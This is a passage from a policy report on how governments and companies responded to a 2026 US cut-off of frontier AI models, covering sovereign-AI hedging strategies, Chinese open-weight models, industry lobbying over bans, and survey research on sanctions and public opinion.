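| EU action plan on AI and cybersecurity | Not yet published in mid-June | Already in preparation |
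| British public computing | £2 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030 | Part of a plan from January 2025 |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million to back domestic companies | Began investing in April 2026 |
| British hardware plan | £1.1 billion, including a £750 million supercomputer | Published in June 2026, but too large to have been prepared in days |
| G7 "trusted partners" scheme | No money or legal right | Leaders discussed it because of the letter |

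The dates of the EU measures come partly from HotNews.ro's *Războiul AI a început deja*, and the British figures from Woodward and Rogoyski. The cut-off may still have influenced these programmes. The EU laws were only proposals in June, and legislators who had just seen two models cut off may be more willing to pass them. New budgets also take time, as Galileo's did. Judged by actions rather than statements, though, the immediate response was mainly diplomatic.

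### Building models or bargaining for access

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers saw the cut-off as a warning but disagreed about what to do next. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing on the scale of Airbus.

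Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos however much it spent. He proposed that European governments secure access by contract, tie it to investment in data centres and back it with credible trade threats. His plan depends on Europe having something the United States would miss. A national security order could still cut off access, because a supplier must obey it even if that means breaking a contract. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who lost the two models in June usually had no contractual remedy.

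Building faces worse cost problems. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a leading model in late 2027 will cost one to three billion dollars. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, whereas Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer, draws about five megawatts. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre already has some 550,000 current-generation chips, about as many as five European gigafactories would have combined. Those gigafactories would still use imported chips, and their electricity would cost roughly twice the American price. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told the Science Media Center that Mistral had fallen far behind over the past two years.

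A state can spend far less if it trains a model that only matches the performance of older ones. Better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same result takes about an eighth as much. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost less than ten million in 2026. Many governments can afford that, and much routine work does not need the newest model. But such a model would not have replaced Mythos 5, which was valuable because it found flaws that weaker models miss.

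Existing national AI programmes have mostly changed how countries depend on foreign technology. A government that builds its own data centre can avoid an American cloud provider's terms, but it still needs American chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The United Arab Emirates and Japan accounted for over two-thirds of all disclosed investment.

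### A layered hedge

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They recommend that other states combine several cheaper protections, so that losing a foreign model weakens their services without stopping them. The costs below are their order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Protection | What the state does | Indicative cost | Remaining weakness |
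|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | Seeks published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies | Diplomatic effort | The supplying state can break its promise |
| Domestic running of models | Operates computers that serve models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips come from abroad |
| National versions of open models | Trains published models further on local languages and data | Under ten million dollars per model | Newer base models may not arrive |
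| Pooled capacity | Shares supercomputers with neighbouring states | Shared among members | Members must agree on who gets priority |
| Testing and skills | Evaluates foreign models and trains people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year for testing and operating skills | Specialists may leave for better-paid jobs |
| Basic security | Patches software, protects passwords and monitors networks | Better value at present than training a model | Does not replace advanced defensive tools |

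For important services, they want at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. The organisation should store the weights itself, have enough computing power to run them, and regularly rehearse switching to the fallback. A hosting site is not enough, since a government can close a download service as easily as an API.

The United States has adopted part of this approach. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, directs US national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. American agencies that do this are guarding against failures by a company, while allied governments also have to guard against the American government.

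Open-weight models have become a more useful fallback. In the British and American tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the benchmark of browser-engine flaws, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A defender who needs to imitate a capable attacker would notice the difference, but a model of this standard is a serious alternative for much everyday work.

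Relying on Chinese open-weight models as a hedge also carries political risk from both Beijing and Washington. China may withhold future models, and companies may stop releasing them even if Beijing doesn't intervene. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing their weights. Woodward and Rogoyski also see a danger from Washington, which was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July. If the United States also began to decide which foreign open models its allies could use, it would control both their main supplier and their alternative.

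The advice to use suppliers in different producing countries is hard for some governments to follow, because in practice it means buying from both the United States and China. Australia has barred DeepSeek from government systems, and the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China in exchange for American chips. Governments like these can follow the advice only for less sensitive work, or by running Chinese weights themselves without using the Chinese company's service.

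Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one episode, and they published their article as a draft before peer review. The June 2026 episode may have been an aberration, since access returned within weeks. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown they have it. American officials have since gained more influence over releases, and some developers reportedly let them approve the customers for their most advanced systems. Even if the episode was an aberration, most of the strategy would still help if a supplier went bankrupt or suffered a long technical failure.

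### National models built on Chinese weights

Two Asian projects show how the fallback works. The Japanese internet company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on a DeepSeek model, and its developers received support from a Japanese government programme. AI Singapore, a state-backed organisation, built a version of Sea-Lion, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. It had built earlier versions on American open models from Meta and Google.

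Starting from someone else's weights saves most of the cost of building a model, because the local team only has to add text and examples that the original lacked. Singapore can run the adapted model on its own computers, examine how it behaves in Thai or Indonesian, and keep users' data in the country.

The local teams have less control over future releases. To match a much better DeepSeek model, Rakuten would have to repeat its own training on the new weights, assuming DeepSeek published them. China's draft export catalogue would let most such releases continue. Rakuten and AI Singapore still risk a change in that policy or in a company's business plan, but they could respond by moving to an American or European base model. Each move takes new training and testing, but AI Singapore's record suggests that a developer can do it.

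Both projects had adopted their Chinese base models before the June order, so neither was a response to it. The more likely reasons are that the Chinese models were good, free to modify and, in Qwen's case, better suited than many competitors to Asian languages. Both projects are evidence that a government can want a national model without being prompted by a foreign restriction.

### The drift that CSIS predicted

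The US diffusion rule of January 2025 gave eighteen allies almost free access to advanced chips, shut out China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and placed most of the world in a middle tier with fixed allocations. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, predicted that these middle-tier countries would gradually move away from American control.

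Each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then the industry standard, through 2027. Because the limit applied to total processing power, CSIS calculated that it would allow only about 13,000 of the newer GB300 chips. A company could qualify for more by meeting strict security conditions and reducing its ties to Chinese suppliers. CSIS thought ambitious countries would resent a policy meant to keep them a generation behind, even if few of them could have reached the frontier without it.

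CSIS expected countries below the top tier of the US AI Diffusion Rule to seek promotion first. Some might then form a "Third Way" by jointly building chips, data centres and models good enough to give them some independence. CSIS also saw that a developer in India or Malaysia could avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights, because the rule exempted published weights. Since China released the most open models, the rule might have strengthened China's AI ecosystem, which it was meant to contain.

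Nobody can test this prediction directly, because the Trump administration withdrew the rule before its main obligations began. Several of the countries then moved closer to Washington. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus and accepted American export conditions and the limits on China. CSIS had expected the Emirates to do fairly well even under the rule. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN has done much the same. No group of middle-tier states is known to have built an independent set of chips and models. One of the closest things to joint action, an Emirati-financed supercomputer in India, uses American chips.

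CSIS was more accurate about open models, at least in direction. Singapore was in the middle tier, and its national programme adopted a Chinese base model, but only about half a year after the rule was withdrawn, so the rule is a poor explanation for the choice. Japan's Rakuten also chose a Chinese model, DeepSeek, although Japan was in the top tier and faced hardly any chip restrictions.

The sharpest complaints about American control came from France, another top-tier country, after the June letter. Tiers mattered much less once the United States issued an order against all foreigners. This suggests CSIS identified a real source of resentment but tied it too closely to one group of countries.

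The chip rule of 16 November 2026 may provide a better test of CSIS's account, because all five countries it names, including Malaysia, belonged to the old middle tier. Malaysia has a lot at stake. Forecasts in the CSIS paper had its data centre capacity rising from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with one Chinese company, ByteDance, expected to lease 628 of them. If Malaysia turned to Chinese chips or open models while similar countries outside the rule did not, that would support CSIS's account. Two weeks after the rule, it was too early to tell whether this was happening.

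### Competing international groupings

China and the United States have each tried to organise other countries' AI supply. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement there in July 2026. Li had warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. That argument was likely to appeal to governments that had faced limits on American chips.

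China's draft export catalogue adds a practical reason to join, because it would ease exports for shared projects among members. This would matter most to a country that wants unpublished technology or a private transfer of weights. Governments join international organisations for many reasons, so a signature alone is weak evidence that a country has chosen Chinese AI.

The American AI Exports Program began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, three days before Li's proposal. It invites groups of companies to offer complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Federal agencies can support approved packages with loans, guarantees and other finance, though the order set no total sum. Foreign governments take part as customers, not members, and Woodward and Rogoyski urge them to demand guarantees of continued supply when buying such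 packages. Without those guarantees, a country that bought the whole package could lose more in the next cut-off than one that bought only the model.

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is closer to an alliance. It covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Participants signed a non-binding declaration, pledging to reduce risky dependence and protect sensitive technology. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were early signatories. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the first two months of 2026. Several of these countries were in the diffusion rule's middle tier, so on paper they moved in the opposite direction from what CSIS had predicted.

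A country could sign the Pax Silica declaration, buy an American package and still join China's organisation, unless Washington made staying out a condition. In Japan and Singapore, formal alignment only loosely matches the technology in use. Both signed the American declaration, but both have prominent national models built on Chinese weights. Their governments apparently see no contradiction between protecting chip supplies with one partner and using free software from another.

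Restrictions on AI models did not create these groupings, all three of which predate the June letter and China's draft catalogue. China had been seeking more influence over international AI rules since at least 2023, and American companies wanted foreign customers whatever Beijing did. The diffusion rule may have influenced the exports programme somewhat, because the administration that withdrew the rule then courted many of the same countries as buyers. Pax Silica is more plausibly a response to a mineral restriction than to any limit on models, since China had announced its broad rare-earth controls two months before the launch and minerals are central to the declaration.

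Restrictions probably helped China recruit signatories, though the evidence is circumstantial. The signing in Shanghai came only weeks after the United States showed that it could cut off its allies, which gave China an excellent argument. Evidence that the argument worked would be a government that was undecided in May and gave the cut-off as its reason for signing in July. The 29 signatures alone are not enough evidence, since many of those governments may have decided long before.

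A state that restricts access to its models can also offer exemptions. France sought trusted-partner status because the United States had closed off the models, and China can promise members easier licences only because it plans to require licences. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producing states to trade access for security commitments, purchases or looser ties with a rival. A country that can download a good enough open model has less need of an exemption, so the United States or China could gain leverage by making the strongest open models harder to obtain.

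## What developers and users did

Companies and individual programmers can respond to a restriction by lobbying against it, switching models or publishing their own. Download counts, code repositories and signed letters record some of these responses. But most users choose a model for its price and quality, so a change in which models they use is seldom evidence that a restriction caused it.

### Whether American controls pushed China towards open models

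Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, made the most direct attempt to measure such an effect. They argue that American controls made AI development more expensive in China and so raised the value of open models, which developers can adapt without training their own from scratch.

Their main test uses GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Programmers who want to change someone else's project usually "fork" it, which means copying it into their own account. Jin and colleagues counted weekly forks of each project around four American measures:

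- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States;
- the export controls on advanced chips of 7 October 2022;
- the expansion of those controls on 17 October 2023;
- a further revision of the export rules on 2 December 2024.

They looked at five weeks around each date and measured changes from the week before it. They compared Chinese with American activity on projects involving large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. Chinese programmers might have become busier in general, so Jin and colleagues then subtracted the same comparison for all other projects:

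(change in China, LLM projects − change in US, LLM projects) − (change in China, other projects − change in US, other projects).

They estimated the effect at 0.143 forks per project per week, against 0.012 in the comparison. That is about one extra fork a week for every seven projects, against one for every 83. They trimmed the most extreme one per cent of the data so that a few very popular projects would not determine the result. Their margins of error account for the similarity between a project's forks in one week and the next. None of their nine supplementary figures repeats the fork analysis with made-up policy dates or another way of identifying countries, either of which would have been a tougher check.

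Jin and colleagues inferred each programmer's location from the time of day, so a tougher check on countries matters. They assigned forks up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If the hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the hours assigned to China run from 8 a.m. until almost 2 a.m. in Beijing. They also cover the whole working day in Europe and India, and the morning in New York, so a burst of forks from Berlin or Bangalore would be counted as Chinese.

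Other events fell within the five-week periods. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, 24 days after the fourth measure, which gave programmers a reason to fork LLM projects regardless of US policy. The first two measures came eight weeks apart, so the period after the first overlaps with the period before the second.

A fork also doesn't show whose model the programmer wanted. Someone in Shanghai who copied code for Meta's Llama, an American model, would count towards the Chinese increase. The test therefore measures programmers' interest in open models, and is little evidence of why Chinese laboratories published theirs.

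None of the four measures restricted open weights, which is the biggest limitation in using this result to judge how people respond to limits on open models. Three controlled chips and related technology, and the fourth was mainly a subsidy law. If the result is right, making one ingredient of AI scarce increased interest in a free substitute. Banning the substitute itself could produce a very different response.

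Jin and colleagues also compared how many papers Chinese and American researchers wrote on AI methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models or using less memory. They compared the number of these papers instead of their share of each country's research, so general growth in Chinese research could produce a gap. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers and a tenth of them concern efficiency. If China's output triples and America's stays the same, the gap in efficiency papers grows from zero to 200, although neither country has changed its priorities.

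### Other reasons for China's shift

Chinese industrial policy favoured open source before the chip controls. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that both governments were already promoting open-source AI by then, and that Beijing made it a larger part of national strategy afterwards. The controls may have strengthened a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

Commercial motives may also explain why Chinese companies release open weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which free weights and low prices attract users, whose improvements attract more users. Brookings likewise treats open release as a way for Chinese companies to win users at home and abroad. Chip controls could be another commercial reason for open release, because a company short of chips cannot serve many customers itself and gains more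 from letting them run the model on their own hardware.

DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 came after all four American measures, so it cannot explain the increase in forks. It is a good explanation for much of what followed, because it showed other Chinese companies that an open release could bring worldwide attention within days. That gave them a strong reason to release their own models openly.

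### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

Claims that Chinese models are taking over are based on several measures of use, each with a different denominator. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen (models made by modifying it) on Hugging Face in March 2026, the largest such family on the site. Gomes puts the number of public models there at more than two million in 2025, so Qwen's family was probably about a twentieth of the total or less.

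The other common measure is usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models through a single account. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, and attributes this to their low cost and to demand from AI agents. *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), a commentary by the investment firm Wing, claims that Chinese models account for most of OpenRouter's traffic.

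In a July 2026 letter published by his office, Senator Tom Cotton asked for wider limits on Chinese models and cited an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American start-ups build on them. The estimate is hard to interpret because it could refer to all start-ups or only those that use open models. If a quarter of start-ups used open models and 80 per cent of that quarter chose Chinese ones, 20 per cent of all start-ups would build on Chinese models.

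| Measure | Figure | Denominator | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face | Over 100,000 | Over two million public models in 2025 | March 2026 |
| Chinese models among OpenRouter's most used | Four | The top six models | April 2026 |
| Chinese share of OpenRouter traffic | A majority, according to Wing | Over 20 trillion tokens a week | Mid-2026 |
| American start-ups building on Chinese models | Nearly 80 per cent | Needs checking: all start-ups, or only users of open models | July 2026 |

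OpenRouter's customers want to compare models and switch easily, so they probably care about price more than most. Its figures leave out anyone who uses ChatGPT's own app, buys directly from a developer or runs a model privately. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because the same budget buys ten times as many tokens from a model that costs a tenth as much. Wing acknowledges that Anthropic and Google still earn more per token.

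Download counts are an unreliable measure of how much a model is used. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it counts once, while an automated system that downloads the same file every night counts hundreds of times a year. The slight Chinese lead in downloads that Meinhardt and colleagues reported could therefore depend on how the site counts downloads.

Whether developers build on Qwen or Llama also depends on the size of the model. Using a public leaderboard with data to March 2025, Jin and colleagues found 207 derivatives of a Qwen model with three billion parameters and only 55 of a similar Llama model. Among models with seven or eight billion parameters, they found 287 derivatives of Llama and 33 of Qwen.

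Jin and colleagues found, however, that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. They think lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from naming Chinese models. Publication delay could also explain much of the gap, because the US patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing. An application filed in January 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's newly released R1 would normally have appeared only in July 2026.

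Download counts and OpenRouter traffic don't isolate the effect of a restriction, because they don't compare similar users who did and didn't face one. A good test might compare how downloads of DeepSeek's weights changed in Italy and Spain after Italy's January 2025 order against the company, but worldwide totals don't allow that comparison. OpenRouter's April ranking also can't support the popular claim that customers left American models after the order against Anthropic, because that order came in June. And most restrictions on Chinese models covered officials, who were probably never a large share of OpenRouter's customers.

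### Whether restrictions move demand out of sight

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that closing access without a supervised alternative moves users to systems that are harder to monitor. If he is right, a restriction leads people who would otherwise have followed the rules to evade them. The mechanism is plausible, but his three main indicators do not measure it.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,300 chips. The case shows that some buyers will break the law to get restricted hardware. But hardware is scarce and expensive, while someone who loses access to one open model can usually download another for free.

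The growth of Hugging Face to more than two million public models is even weaker evidence. It happened while open models were freely available, so a lack of access did not cause it. Gomes points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models at home, where no cloud company can monitor them. This makes restrictions harder to enforce.

His third indicator is the most relevant to the claim. The research company Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Workers plainly ignore some bans. But the figure combines suspicion with proof, and a company with one disobedient employee counts the same as a company with thousands. It also doesn't show how many employees obeyed. If a ban cut use from 80 per cent of staff to 10 per cent, the company would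 still be among the 69 per cent.

Gomes also mentions users switching to foreign APIs in his conclusion, but he gives no figures. One known case partly fits his argument. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model, which no provider supervised, to investigate the July attack, but it did so because of the safeguards on commercial models rather than a government restriction.

Testing the claim properly would require measuring total use, including private use, before and after a restriction to find how much moved and how much stopped. Gomes himself makes a more careful version of the argument, accepting that restrictions can reduce real risks and saying only that displacement may offset the gain.

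### How American companies split in July 2026

Kimi K3's debut in July 2026 made it urgent to choose between cheap Chinese models and American security policy. Some officials had wanted to act earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025, besides the Entity List proposals, the National Security Agency and a White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.

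On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to oppose a ban, according to The Next Web. The signatories, who wrote through the newly formed Little Tech Association and included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, argued that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. They have an interest in cheap models, since every request to a more expensive one reduces their income. The prediction of hundreds of failures is probably too high if many of them could switch to an American or European open model, but some would still lose money and customers by switching.

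Two days later a much broader group published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first signatories, and the list later grew to more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a leading one only when they need to. They add that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

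The signatories accept that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find faults in an open model. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government for shared data and testing tools, and for more computing power for start-ups and researchers. They also want it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

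The statement does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still support limits on Chinese models. This helps explain OpenAI's position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the statement, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that progress by Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness". The spokesperson also called for a national framework to test new models and manage risks, but the company has not explained how the framework would work. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that "having more models is a good thing".

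The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder. On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that his company had ever advocated a ban on open weights. Both accounts could be accurate if the lobbying was for limits narrower than a ban.

Amodei gave his reasons in a statement for Anthropic. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military domination or repression. He thinks American companies' use of Chinese weights has no bearing on that danger, because the makers of the most dangerous model might never publish it. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open models may increase that risk, he argues, but banning American companies from using them would not help, since the attackers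 are unlikely to be law-abiding businesses.

He asks instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the joint statement's claim that wide access tends to help defenders. In biology, for example, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop.

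Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the statement's most prominent holdout, and the company's critics see a commercial motive. Anthropic would benefit from all three of its proposals. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and a safety test before release could be harder on open developers, who cannot withdraw a model that later turns out to be dangerous. David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, is among those who warn that the largest companies could use safety rules to keep competitors out.

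In another article, The Next Web compares the joint statement with Anthropic's objection to the June order, which was that other models already offered the capability that worried officials. Amodei makes a similar case against banning Chinese weights. His main disagreement with the signatories is over whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, and neither side offered measurements to settle it.

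Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that principle explains much of any side's behavior. The table adds to her account of the companies' interests.

| Company or group | Public position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Little Tech Association | Keep Chinese open weights available | Cheap models reduce its members' costs |
| Nvidia | Do not restrict open models | Sells chips to run them, while large customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic look for alternatives to its chips |
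| Microsoft and Google | Signed the joint statement | Sell access to open models through their own services |
| Replit, a coding platform | A ban would set an "awful precedent" | Relies on other companies' models and found K3 very good at design |
| OpenAI | Signed the joint statement, but wants a national framework | Loses business to cheap models, but also dislikes officials deciding what it may release |
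| Anthropic | No ban, but controls on chips and distillation, and mandatory tests | Sells closed models and faces price pressure from Chinese ones |

Several customers were already dividing their work between countries. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash, the delivery company, planned to keep sensitive tasks with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they were much cheaper. DoorDash also signed the joint statement. Since Fortune gives price as the reason, the plan is poor evidence of hedging against action by the US government. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand warned that foreign customers would hedge by avoiding American models for critical work if the government could suddenly withdraw them, but nobody has counted how many customers have done this.

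The companies' campaign probably had some effect. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating whether to intervene, with options including sanctions and trade bans. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises another New York Times report, says the administration backed off for the time being after the industry objected. Officials also wanted to protect a trade truce with China, so they may already have been reluctant to impose a ban. Still, American users of Chinese models had an immediate reason to resist one, and unlike Beijing they could press officials from inside the country.

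Cotton proposed limits that would mostly not apply to private users. He wanted to extend the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to stop all federal contractors from using them, partly to create demand for American alternatives. A contractor with a mixed system like DoorDash's might then have to choose between its government contracts and its cheapest supplier.

### Measures between companies

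Companies can restrict each other without waiting for a government. American developers can close the accounts of anyone they catch breaking their rules against distillation. To find them, a developer might look for many similar requests from accounts that appear linked. Anthropic's detection work led to its February claim that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts. Such methods risk blocking honest customers, since a university testing a model could also send thousands of similar questions.

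A company blocked by one provider can move to another, so competing providers have a reason to cooperate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI had also complained about distillation in a February letter to lawmakers, according to PBS. These measures predate Kimi K3 and were a response to alleged copying, not to any Chinese restriction.

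It is disputed how much measures against distillation can slow Chinese developers. Amodei thinks distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. Brookings accepts that distillation is a serious problem but argues that it improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made real advances of their own. Both views imply that better detection would delay Chinese developers somewhat, but Amodei's implies a longer delay.

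In China, Alibaba has reportedly banned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Alibaba had ordinary reasons for the ban, though it looks like retaliation. A programming tool that runs on an American company's servers can expose source code to that company, and Alibaba sells competing models. Anthropic probably lost little, since it does not officially offer its models in China.

### American open models as a substitute

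American companies that want an alternative to Chinese weights need someone to keep publishing good ones. Nvidia has tried to organise this through the Nemotron Coalition, named after its own family of open models, and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which concerns open security tools. The coalition began in March 2026, before the order against Anthropic and the release of K3, so neither event can have prompted it. The alliance followed in July, when the dispute over Chinese models and the attack on Hugging Face both gave companies a reason to join.

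The US government has begun to support American open-weight models. Jin and colleagues cite the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which treats open weights as infrastructure for scientific research, and Cotton asked for official support for an American open ecosystem. Such support would make a future ban on Chinese models less disruptive for American companies, which could weaken their opposition to one.

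Meta has reportedly moved in the other direction. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as a pioneer of open-weight models in a field that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. Meta still signed the joint statement a year later. A company can support other people's freedom to publish while keeping its own best model closed, and may benefit if free models weaken its competitors.

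Meta's reported retreat also makes the usage figures harder to interpret. Developers who had built on Llama and wanted a newer open model had fewer strong American options, so some would have moved to Qwen or DeepSeek even without government restrictions.

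## Experiments, simulation games and surveys

No known published experiment has tested how people react when a foreign government restricts open-weight AI models or backs one dominant developer. The closest experiments are about economic sanctions and rivalry between the United States and China. They show fairly consistently that people come to dislike a country that pressures theirs, but not that people rally behind their own leaders. Simulation games are closer to the subject, since players can nationalise AI companies and attack a rival's project, but the rules partly determine the outcomes.

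### Sanctions and public opinion

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and then ask everyone the same question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the information caused the difference.

Frye (2017), in *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?*, used this method in Russia, which had been under American and European sanctions since 2014. In November 2016, interviewers asked a national sample of 2,000 people to rate their support for the Russian leadership from 1 to 5, after reminding some of them of the sanctions. Frye repeated the survey with 1,600 people in January 2017, when interviewers told one group that the United States had imposed sanctions because of Russia's annexation of Crimea.

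| Survey | Reminder | Average support for the leadership | Difference from no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | None | 3.52 | — |
| November 2016 | US sanctions | 3.40 | −0.12 |
| November 2016 | EU sanctions | 3.46 | −0.06 |
| January 2017 | None | 3.59 | — |
| January 2017 | US sanctions | 3.71 | +0.12 |
| January 2017 | US sanctions over Crimea | 3.95 | +0.36 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Frye calls it a rise of 36 percentage points, but it is 0.36 points on a five-point scale, or 9 per cent of the scale's range. He attributes the difference to the popularity of the annexation, not to the sanctions. Leaders often incur sanctions by doing something their public likes, so high ratings under sanctions don't show that the sanctions caused them.

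The reminder did lower the United States' average rating, from 2.10 to 1.92 in the first survey, and the second survey gave similar results. This drop may not last, because people who heard that President Trump was expected to weaken the sanctions rated the United States above the baseline. Frye's later journal article, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, reports that information about sanctions led some groups to withdraw support from the Russian government.

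By the time of these surveys, Russians had lived with sanctions for more than two years, so reminding them of the sanctions cannot show how they felt when the sanctions were new. Frye also suggests that the sanctions produced no rally because they targeted particular companies and individuals and did the public little harm.

Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018), in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, did find a backlash in Israel. They first studied the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods produced in the West Bank, which increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. They then ran a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and the country or body imposing it. Respondents were likely to support concessions only if a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott, which Grossman and colleagues consider very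 unlikely. This fits Drezner's expectation that allies have more success with sanctions than adversaries do, but it suggests that even an ally would have to impose a comprehensive boycott.

The Russian and Israeli results are compatible, because Frye asked about support for leaders and Grossman and colleagues asked about support for policies. Hostility to the sender rose in both countries. Economic harm is a poor explanation for the Israeli backlash, since a label does much less damage than a boycott. The territorial dispute probably mattered more, as it apparently did when Frye's interviewers mentioned Crimea.

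A ban on a foreign AI model seldom affects anything people care about as much as territory, but a government can try to connect it to national pride. China's commerce ministry did so in July 2026 when it called American accusations against Moonshot "AI hegemony". If the Russian and Israeli findings carry over, an American ban on Chinese models would lower Chinese opinion of the United States. It might also increase support for retaliation if people saw it as an attempt to hold China back rather than as a dispute over software.

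### Threat perceptions in China and the United States

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics to look for the thinking behind the security dilemma, in which each side mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. They found evidence of it, especially among Chinese respondents. Asking people to consider the other country's perspective changed their policy preferences, but often towards escalation. Someone who imagines how threatened a rival feels may conclude that the rival is about to do something dangerous.

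Abbe (2026) gives American defence planners a similar warning in a monograph on competition with China. American observers tend to project their own way of thinking onto Beijing, while Chinese observers tend to start from an adversarial view of the United States. Abbe still considers perspective taking necessary for anticipating Chinese decisions, but not sufficient.

Reassuring facts did not help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider one of the following:

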